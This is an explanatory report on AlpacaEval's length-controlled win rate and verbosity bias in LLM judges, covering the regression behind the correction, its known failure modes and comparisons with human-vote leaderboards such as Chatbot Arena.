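# Length-controlled AlpacaEval and verbosity bias in LLM judges

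## How AlpacaEval scores models and how verbosity bias is measured

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that gives a chatbot 805 instructions, has another language model judge each answer against that of a fixed reference model, and turns the comparisons into a single percentage. Researchers at Stanford University released it in 2023 as a quick substitute for human evaluation, and by March 2024 its public leaderboard held more than 120 models. The judge favoured longer answers, so developers could raise a chatbot's score by making it wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) proposed a regression that estimates what the score would be if both answers were equally long. That estimate, the length-controlled win rate, became the default score in March 2024. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's explainer, the leaderboard was last updated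 on 27 December 2024, so it contains none of the frontier models of 2025 and 2026.

Unlike a multiple-choice question, an open-ended question such as "How did US states get their names?" has no answer key, because many quite different answers would be acceptable. Older automatic metrics score a text by its similarity to reference answers, but Dubois and colleagues point out that it is hard to collect references diverse enough to cover every acceptable answer. People can compare two answers directly, but they are slow and expensive. The AlpacaEval project paid crowd workers about $300 per thousand comparisons, which took roughly ten hours of work, while GPT-4 did a thousand for $13.60 in 24 minutes. Evaluators therefore use a language model as a judge, either to choose the better of two answers or to grade a single answer.

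### From 805 comparisons to one number

AlpacaEval 2.0, the version in use since January 2024, compares every evaluated model with a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, whose 805 answers come with the software. The evaluated model answers the same instructions. For each instruction, the software pairs the two answers and shuffles their order, because judges tend to favour whichever answer they see first. The software derives the random seed from the instruction, so the shuffle is the same for every model.

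The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, reads the instruction and both answers and replies with a single token that names the better one. The software then looks past the token to the probabilities behind it. If the judge put 0.7 on the evaluated model's answer and 0.3 on the baseline's, the comparison contributes 0.7. Two identical answers contribute a half. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, in per cent:

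raw win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈₀₅) / 805

where pᵢ is the judge's probability of preferring the evaluated model's answer to instruction i. With only three instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the model would lose two comparisons out of three and still score 50 per cent, since it lost one of them narrowly. The measure has some convenient properties. It stays between 0 and 100, the baseline scores exactly 50 against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30 into 70.

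AlpacaEval's stored annotations record each preference on a scale from 1 to 2, where 2 favours the evaluated model, so the win rate is the mean preference minus one. One line of the documentation describes the preference minus one as the probability that the baseline's answer is preferred, which contradicts the formula a few lines below it.

Version 1 used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as its baseline and GPT-4 as its judge, and it counted each comparison as a win or loss. By 2024 that baseline was too weak. GPT-4 beat it 95.3 per cent of the time, but the same leaderboard entry scored 23.6 per cent against GPT-4 Turbo. The new judge cost about half as much as the old one, and its single-token reply cut the cost further. The maintainers were surprised to find that the shorter reply and the use of probabilities also reduced the judge's bias toward longer answers. Most of the project's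 published figures on length bias apply to the version 1 judge, not its successor.

### Counting how often the longer answer wins

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. A judge's overall preference for longer answers is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how much of it is warranted by quality. The ways of testing a judge differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

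The simplest test of verbosity bias counts how often a judge picks the longer of two answers. The AlpacaEval team used about 650 examples, each judged by four crowd workers from a pool of 16 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When the two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, the version 1 judge picked the longer one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the crowd workers. Other judges ranged from 59 to 79 per cent.

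The team also scored a rule that always picks the longest answer. It matched the human majority on 62.2 per cent of the examples, while the GPT-4 judge matched it on 69.2 per cent. A single human's vote matched the majority of the other three on 65.7 per cent.

At the time these numbers looked reassuring. The judge preferred the longer answer only four percentage points more often than people did, and it agreed with the majority more often than an individual person did. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the earlier framework for simulating human feedback that supplied the votes, had found much the same, with 65 per cent agreement for its simulated evaluator and 66 per cent for a held-out human. If people prefer longer answers, a judge that imitates them should too, and removing that preference might well have lowered its agreement with the votes. Dubois and colleagues give this as the reason AlpacaEval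 randomised the order of answers from the start but did not control for length.

The 62.2 per cent figure deserved more suspicion than it got, because it put a rule that ignores content within four points of a human reader. Agreement with these votes can therefore hardly show whether a judge reads the answers or only compares their lengths. The maintainers suspected their own annotation procedure, having noticed that the crowd workers often put style above factual accuracy. The votes also could not show how people feel about answers several times as long, since AlpacaFarm capped answers at 300 tokens, while AlpacaEval allows 2,000.

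More fundamentally, all of this describes a fixed collection of answers. Length may predict quality well in such a collection, but once developers start adding length for its own sake, the judge keeps rewarding it even though it no longer predicts quality.

Later work still counts how often a judge picks the longer answer, but compares this with people's choices on the same pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than humans did and Llama 3.3-70B by 9.9, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about two points less. When the annotators called a tie but the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7 per cent of the time. Human ties roughly control for quality, and the preference for longer answers remained.

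*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses another variant, which is a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is preferred minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is preferred. The difference is largest for a judge that always picks the longer answer and zero for one whose errors are unrelated to length.

### Padded pairs

Even a comparison with human votes does not show what the extra words in longer answers contain. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the higher scores of longer answers to their greater "information mass". Longer answers often say more, and a reader may reasonably prefer that.

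Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that collecting more comparisons of the ordinary kind cannot settle the matter. Suppose the chance that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends on

θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)

where θ is an answer's quality, x its wordiness and c the judge's bias. Now add δx to the quality of every answer and take δ off the bias. The two changes cancel, and every predicted verdict stays the same. A biased judge facing padded answers and a fair judge facing long answers that really are better would therefore leave identical records. In 48 sets of real verdicts the data favoured no value of c over any other, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help. What does help is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. Quality then drops out of the comparison, and whatever preference remains belongs to the judge.

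Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of short and long answers to 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each short answer, averaging 64 words, and then an expanded version, averaging 178 words, meant to add elaboration but no new facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

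The positive scores are large enough to take seriously, but the negative ones are too small to rely on without more data. With 50 pairs, the standard error can reach 0.14, and Claude's −0.12 reflects a net difference of only six verdicts. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expansion" was also shorter than the original. Soumik scored each pair by actual length, which corrects the calculation, but the longer text in those 16 pairs is the original, not a padded version.

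A control experiment cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 per cent of their length. Each of the five judges identified the complete version in 88 to 100 per cent of cases, so the judges that reward padding can also detect when an answer is missing something.

The wording of the judge's prompt also mattered, though less than the choice of judge and not for every model. When Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's verbosity bias went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at +0.40 and Llama's barely changed. Verbosity bias therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, and a figure measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

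Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. When shown the same content in markdown, with headings and bullet points, and in plain prose, four of the five strongly preferred the markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Llama was the only judge whose formatting bias was smaller than its length bias. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators, one of them the paper's author, chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Two annotators are a small sample, but the gap is wide. A correction that looks only at length can miss formatting bias, because a developer can add headings and bullet points without adding many words.

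The measured bias also depends on the type of padding. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in every pair when the added clauses sounded authoritative but had no content, yet it marked answers down for obvious filler. A test that uses obvious filler can therefore make a judge appear to have no verbosity bias, or even to prefer shorter answers.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, account for judges that favor padding and judges that dislike it. They pad the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another, because a judge that dislikes padding errs only when the better answer is padded. They also send each unpadded prompt twice and subtract the verdicts that change between runs, so that they don't count inconsistency as bias.

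### Correlating length with the verdict

The third approach needs no special material. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on the 2,391 comparisons of MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot answers with expert votes. The Pearson correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that verbosity has become a minor concern under standard pairwise prompts, but caution that they tried only one prompt.

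All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, and the two sets of results do not fit together easily:

| Judge | Padded pairs (Soumik) | Markdown over prose (Soumik) | Length–verdict correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
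| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because a judge could score high on padded pairs and still show a modest correlation on MT-Bench. The two answers in a padded pair are designed to be equal in quality, so a slight preference for length can decide every pair. Most ordinary pairs differ in quality, so the same preference may seldom change the outcome. The prompts also differed. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of the models that have it, while Soumik asked every judge to give reasons.

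But these correlations are too small to call modest. If length differences follow a bell curve and a judge picks the longer answer with probability p whatever the gap, the correlation is about 0.8 × (2p − 1). AlpacaEval's first judge picked the longer answer 68 per cent of the time, which would give a correlation of 0.29. The largest value among the 21 judges, 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini, corresponds to picking the longer answer 50.6 per cent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the same model's behaviour in *PRIMEAPE*. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, even a fair judge would probably pick them more often than that. Chance alone moves a correlation over 2,391 pairs by about 0.02, so the differences between the judges can't be distinguished from chance.

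The near-zero correlations may come from the calculation itself. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, but they do not state how they coded the reversed runs or the ties. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer, and the calculation records which position won but keeps the length difference from the original order. Each pair then counts once as a win for the longer answer and once as an apparent win for the shorter, so the correlation is exactly zero even though the judge is as biased as possible. There is no evidence that this happened, and the raw verdicts, which the team plans to release, would show whether it did. Until then, the near-zero values are weak evidence that the bias has gone.

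Norman and colleagues misattribute the measure to Dubois and colleagues, who instead told models to answer concisely or in detail and recorded how much the win rate changed. The correlations in Dubois and colleagues' paper compare whole rankings of models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers.

Other 2026 studies also find a length effect in answers that nobody had padded. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), judges from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families favoured longer answers by 9.1, 11.2 and 5.9 percentage points, while a trained reward model, Skywork, showed no significant preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for which model wrote them and where they appeared. On one of its two datasets, a doubling in length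 was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. Neither result comes from pairs with identical content, so some of the medical result may reflect completeness that a doctor would also want.

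## How to compute the length-controlled win rate, and where it fails

Dubois and colleagues correct a biased judge's scores after the fact, using only the verdicts the judge has already given. The corrected score estimates what the win rate would be if the evaluated model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Anyone who has kept the verdicts can compute it with one command of the AlpacaEval software.

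A model can win a comparison because it writes better answers, or because it writes longer ones and the judge favors length. In causal inference terms, length is a mediator because the choice of model affects it and it affects the verdict. Dubois and colleagues treat the path through length as unwanted and estimate the effect that remains without it. Statisticians call this the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of swapping one model for another with the mediator held fixed, here at a length difference of zero.

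Removing the effect of length on the judge's preferences removes more than verbosity bias. Suppose a model's answers are longer because they include a useful second example, and the judge rewards them for it. The correction removes that reward along with any reward for padding, because both come with added length. Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation their simplifying assumption that one wants to compare models as if they wrote equally long answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* rejects the whole approach for a related reason. It argues that length affects what people prefer, so adjusting for it afterward is unreliable.

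### The regression

Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the answer of the evaluated model m to that of the baseline b as

P = logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ ]

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half.

The model term, θ(m) − θ(b), is the evaluated model's general advantage or disadvantage once the other terms have accounted for their share.

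In the length term, d is the evaluated answer's length minus the baseline answer's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is a coefficient fitted for each model. Dubois and colleagues used tanh because they expected extra length to bring strongly diminishing returns. The function's value is 0.76 when d is one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and nearly 1 at three.

The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions suit the baseline better than others. For example, the baseline might be much stronger at coding than at anything else. Each instruction has its own γ, and ψ sets how closely a model's results follow that pattern. The term explains some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise. It does not block a second unwanted causal path, because the choice of model does not affect how hard an instruction is.

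To get the length-controlled win rate, the software sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predictions over the 805 instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × average of logistic[ θ(m) − θ(b) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ ]

Fitting takes two stages because all models share the γ values. The software first fits one regression jointly across all models on the leaderboard, with ψ(m) − ψ(b) fixed at one, and keeps only the γ values. It then holds those values fixed and fits θ, φ and ψ separately for each model. The baseline never changes, so its θ and ψ can be merged into the evaluated model's. With 128 models, there are 1,189 parameters to estimate from 103,040 comparisons. Dubois and colleagues also use five-fold cross-validation and a penalty on large weights to guard against overfitting when there are fewer models or instructions.

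Fitting each model separately keeps existing scores unchanged when a new model is added. But the γ values depend on which models were on the leaderboard when the maintainers estimated them. Dubois and colleagues concede that refitting would improve the estimates, but they did not think this justified changing the whole leaderboard for every new model.

Like the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate is 50 per cent when a model is compared with itself, and swapping the two models turns a score into 100 minus that score. In the first case, the length difference is zero and the other parameters cancel, so the bracket is zero. In the second, every term reverses its sign, and logistic(−z) = 1 − logistic(z). Any extra term that reverses its sign in the same way would preserve both properties, so the method could also control for other features, such as the use of lists. The fitted parameters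 can also predict the win rate between two models that the judge never compared directly.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has a model term of −0.5, a length coefficient of 0.9 and an instruction term of 0, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The bracket is then

−0.5 + 0.9 × tanh(1) = −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.762 = 0.185

and logistic(0.185) gives a predicted win probability of 54.6 per cent. With the length difference set to zero, only the −0.5 remains, and logistic(−0.5) gives 37.8 per cent. The model looks slightly better than the baseline at its actual length and clearly worse at equal length.

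If the answer were three standard deviations longer, the uncorrected probability would rise only to 59.8 per cent, because tanh has almost levelled off by then.

### Asking for longer and shorter answers

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran six models three times each: once with no special request, once asked to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and once asked to "Answer with as much detail as possible." They call a metric gameable if such a request changes the score a lot.

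| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | LC, concise | LC, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and verbose versions shrank from 41 points to 10. Dubois and colleagues measure gameability as the normalised standard deviation of the scores across the three prompts, and report that it fell from 25 per cent to 10. The first figure is 26 per cent in their table, and the project's documentation reports a fall from about 21 per cent to about 6. By any of these figures, the correction removed more than half of the effect.

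The improvement was uneven. Mixtral's corrected score hardly changed with answer length, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by writing more, compared with 15 before the correction. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain from writing more grew from 5.4 points to 6.2. Its corrected scores are about twice its raw ones, so the gain shrank relative to the score, but the absolute gain matters more to a developer trying to climb a leaderboard.

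Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A model that tries to be brief can leave out something the reader needed, and a length correction should not compensate for that. The prompt test cannot show how much of the gap comes from missing content and how much comes from bias that the regression did not remove.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found a similar weakness in a version of the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey length limits. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent when only the target length changed. That range is wide enough to change its ranking, since Mistral Medium, Claude 2 and Samba-CoE-v0.2 all scored between 27.6 and 28.6 per cent on the March 2024 leaderboard. The paper argues that many questions have no well-defined proper length, and recommends stating the desired length in the instruction.

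### Cutting off the bad answers

A developer who knows the formula could also exploit it directly. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting chatbot was nearly useless, and its raw win rate was 3.7 per cent, but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9 per cent when the regression had no penalty on the length coefficient.

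The regression failed because the attack made quality correlate with length. Every very short answer lost, and answers of normal length tended to win. A large positive φ fits this pattern well, since it attributes the losses to shortness. Setting the length difference to zero then removes the supposed handicap, so the formula predicts that the truncated answers would have done much better at full length.

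Dubois and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on φ, the length coefficient. Because a large φ now increases the loss, the regression fits poor results with the model term first and uses the length term only for what is left over. The penalty lowered the truncated chatbot's score to 12.2 per cent and had no perceptible effect on ordinary models.

Even with the penalty, the attack more than triples the raw score. It would still be a poor strategy for anyone with access to GPT-4, because the three older GPT-4 entries on the same leaderboard scored between 30.2 and 38.1 per cent with their answers intact. A milder form of the problem could arise unintentionally. If a model replies in one line whenever it cannot do a task, its failures will be shorter than its successes, and the regression may attribute some of those failures to length and correct for them.

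### Other ways to correct for length

Before choosing the regression, Dubois and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods proposed by AlpacaEval users. The last column of the table below shows how many points the truncation attack adds to the raw score of 3.7.

| Score | How it treats length | Gameability | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No adjustment | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | Predicts verdicts at a length difference of zero | 10% | 8.5 |
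| Length-normalised | Divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | Averages the win rate on longer answers and the win rate on shorter ones | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced score is easy to understand, but it is unreliable when one group is small, because each group counts for half of the total regardless of its size. After the truncation attack, the few intact answers make up nearly all of the longer group. They win most of their comparisons, so they alone can raise the score toward 50 per cent. A model that isn't gaming the score but nearly always writes longer answers than the baseline has a related problem, since half of its score depends on a handful of shorter answers.

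Length normalisation did surprisingly well, and it resisted truncation better than the regression did. Its main defect is that the result no longer behaves like a win rate, because the two models' scores need not add up to 100. Suppose the more verbose model has a raw score of 70 and a divisor of 1.2, while the other has a raw score of 30 and a divisor of 0.8. The adjusted scores are 58.3 and 37.5, which add up to 95.8. Dubois and colleagues chose the regression because its scores do add up to 100, it has a clear causal meaning, and it did slightly better on everything except truncation, including agreement with Chatbot Arena.

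*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes changing the reference answers instead of adjusting the score. Its AdapAlpaca benchmark has five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares each evaluated answer with a reference answer from the same band, which removes the need to estimate the result at equal length. However, answers of different lengths are then compared with different references, and the quality of those references may vary. The paper acknowledges that forcing a length can alter an answer's quality, so a reference that GPT-4 Turbo had to extend to 900 words may be worse than the one it would have written without a length requirement.

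### Models that never write short answers

The regression can estimate a model's score at equal length only if some of the model's answers are close to the baseline's length. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval never checks this. In causal inference, the requirement that the data include cases on both sides of a comparison is called positivity. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the data contain no evidence of how its shorter answers would fare.

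If every answer from the invented model in the worked example were one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term would be the same in every comparison, and only its sum with the model term, 0.185, would affect the predictions. (This example treats the standard deviation as a fixed number. The software computes it from the length differences, so it would be zero if they were all identical.) A model term of 0.185 with no length effect would fit the verdicts equally well, but it would give a length-controlled win rate of 54.6 per cent instead of the original 37.8. As with the ambiguity that Xu and colleagues described, more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

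The penalty on φ then favours the version without a length effect, so the fit moves toward 54.6 per cent and the verbose model keeps most of its advantage. This safeguard against truncation therefore tends to under-correct for models that are always verbose. This is an inference from the formula, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test it.

The length term varies because answers differ in length, but tanh flattens much of this variation. If a model's answers are two to four standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh value ranges only from 0.96 to just under 1, so the regression has very little variation from which to estimate a length effect.

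D'Oosterlinck and colleagues doubted one of their own results for this reason. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised its length-controlled score by 7.0 points. The same training added at most 2.5 points on the version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, that they used for their main comparison. Their best model on MixEval-Hard gained 7.7 points there but only 5.1 on AlpacaEval. Its answers had grown by an average of 520 characters, compared with 1,883 for the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

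That is a reason for suspicion, but weak evidence of a failure. The 1,883 characters are an increase over Llama's earlier answers, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do not report how many of the new answers were longer than the baseline's. The model had also been trained on writing by GPT-4 Turbo, which was the judge, so the judge's bias toward its own style could explain some of the gain. The AlpacaEval maintainers say that fine-tuning on the judge's outputs does not seem to affect win rates much, but they do not rule it out. Length also did not reliably bring a high score in these experiments, since another of the fine-tuned models wrote over 12,000 characters more than before and lost 22 points.

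*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* provides a more direct check by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's answers at several lengths with its ordinary answers. As the average length grew from 146 words to 708, the raw win rate rose from 20.7 to 71.2 per cent, while the length-controlled rate rose only from 43.8 to 54.3. But at 913 words, the raw rate fell only to 67.0 per cent, while the length-controlled rate fell to 36.2.

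In the 200–400 word band, the answers averaged 355 words, close to the baseline's 364, and the raw and corrected win rates were both about 47. This is the closest available observation of what the win rate would be at equal length. Compared with it, the corrected rate was 7 points too high at 708 words, as expected if the regression under-corrects, but 11 points too low at 913 words. The longest answers may have been worse, since the raw rate also fell between 708 and 913 words, but it fell only 4 points while the corrected rate fell 18. The penalty therefore pulls the regression toward under-correction but doesn't guarantee it. When nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the fitted length effect may be badly wrong in either direction.

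D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers, so that the regression has data on both. However, asking for brevity can also change what the model includes in its answer.

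## Checking the corrected score against human votes

A score that is hard to inflate can still rank chatbots incorrectly. Dubois and colleagues therefore compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's to see whether the correction brought AlpacaEval closer to human opinion.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, and according to Arena's *How It Works*, the site reveals the two models' names only after the vote. Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength β and assumes that

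P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

The fitted strengths are the ones that best predict the recorded votes. The site converts them to a scale like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time.

Dubois and colleagues treat this ranking as a "silver standard". They suspected that internet users might reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy, but the ranking was the largest public source of human judgements.

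### What the rise from 0.94 to 0.98 means

Thirty-eight models appeared on both leaderboards. The Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one. The two simpler corrections, length balancing and length normalisation, reached 0.95 and 0.96.

Without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With 38 models, 0.94 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 3.8 places, and 0.98 to about 2.2.

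That would be a useful improvement, but the statistical evidence for it is modest. Dubois and colleagues tested the gain with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data. The p-value was 0.07 against raw AlpacaEval and 0.06 against MT-Bench, which had 34 models in common with the Arena. Neither meets the usual 0.05 threshold, although they describe the increase as significant. They also considered the correlation when choosing between corrections, which tends to inflate the correlation of the one chosen.

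A high correlation also doesn't show that a score ranks similar models correctly. Models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard won between 2 and 50 per cent of their comparisons, and almost any sensible test can tell the weakest from the strongest. If a ranking of 38 models put the top ten in exactly reverse order and got the other 28 right, its correlation with the Arena would still be 0.96, higher than the raw win rate's. Reversing only the top five would give 0.996. The 0.98 correlation is therefore little help to a developer choosing between two of the best models.

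The figure also applies to the models of early 2024, most of which were weaker than the judge, so it does not show how well GPT-4 Turbo would rank models much stronger than itself.

### Why removing length helps when voters like it too

Crowd workers chose the longer answer nearly as often as AlpacaEval's first judge did. If Arena voters share this preference, one might have expected removing the effect of length to reduce the judge's agreement with them.

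The judge may have a much stronger preference for length than the voters do. Suppose voters give one point of credit for extra length and the judge gives three. A judge that gave none would be one point away from the voters instead of two. Removing the preference completely helps whenever it is more than twice as strong as the voters'. The judge's preference was well under twice as strong as the crowd workers', but they were comparing short answers. The gap may be wider when a model writes several times as much.

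The mix of models on the leaderboard is a better explanation. In March 2024, a small open model that Snorkel had fine-tuned from Mistral averaged 2,616 characters per answer and had a raw win rate of 34.9 per cent. Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388 characters and scored 29.0, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 and scored 15.8. The correction lowered the Snorkel model's score to 30.0 and raised Claude 3 Opus to 40.4 and GPT-4 to 30.2. As a result, GPT-4 rose 20 places and Snorkel's model fell eight.

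Dubois and colleagues found that proprietary models generally gained from the length correction. Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, lost the most. This fits their hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's bias. When the wordiest models are not the best ones, removing the advantage of length can improve agreement with human votes even if voters like long answers. If the best models of a later generation were also the wordiest, the same correction could reduce agreement.

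Arena can also adjust the votes themselves. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, introduced style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how they added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z values measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Li and colleagues divide the difference in length by the combined length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a value of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

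AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena applies the same γ values to all models. Arena can therefore estimate the effect of length from votes on other models even if one model never writes short answers. A single developer would also find it hard to distort a coefficient that depends on votes on all models. But Arena has to assume that length helps every model equally.

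Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style factor and formatting was secondary. For most of the language-model judges that Soumik tested, formatting mattered more than length, but those tests used specially written pairs instead of ordinary conversations.

With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Li and colleagues warn that style control has the same weakness as AlpacaEval's correction, because length may correlate with real quality, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step.

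Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes another leaderboard based on human votes, also found strong preferences for length and formatting. The leaderboard's ranking adjusts for length, formatting, and loading time.

The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena predates the Arena's style control, so it compares a length-corrected judge with uncorrected human votes. Even a judge with no verbosity bias would not match such votes perfectly. A comparison with style-controlled votes would be a better test of the length correction.

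### Matching lengths instead of correcting for them

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The final version, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), divides an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. The paper measures information mass by the answer's conditional entropy.

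To test the idea, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Answers pasted three times over, which made them longer but no more informative, won only 12.7 per cent of comparisons. Answers of ordinary length filled with broad, unrelated details won 11.9 per cent. Asking the model for detailed answers raised the win rate to 65.8 per cent, and asking for brief ones lowered it to 16.0 per cent.

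These results show that the judge does not simply count words, but they do not show that the extra words it rewards are informative. An answer pasted three times is obviously defective, but Xu and colleagues found that a judge always chose the longer answer when the padding sounded authoritative. The entropy measure cannot show whether the extra words are informative because it does not capture relevance. Answers full of unrelated details scored 0.58, and ordinary ones scored 0.57.

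The paper's human study is a more serious challenge to the regression. It used 25 people from the technology industry with expertise in language models, five for each part of the 805 instructions. They judged answers from three models, each prompted to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical (the "enhanced" prompt). One test compared the answers with AlpacaEval's ordinary reference answers, and the other with AdapAlpaca's references from the same 200-word length band. The table shows win rates in per cent.

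| Model and prompt | Human votes | Raw | LC | Human votes, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
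| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

With the ordinary references, the raw win rate differed from the human votes by an average of 3.9 points, and the length-controlled rate differed by an average of 13.6. With matched references, the judge and the human raters differed by 1.0 point. The paper concludes that the length-controlled rate has inherent problems.

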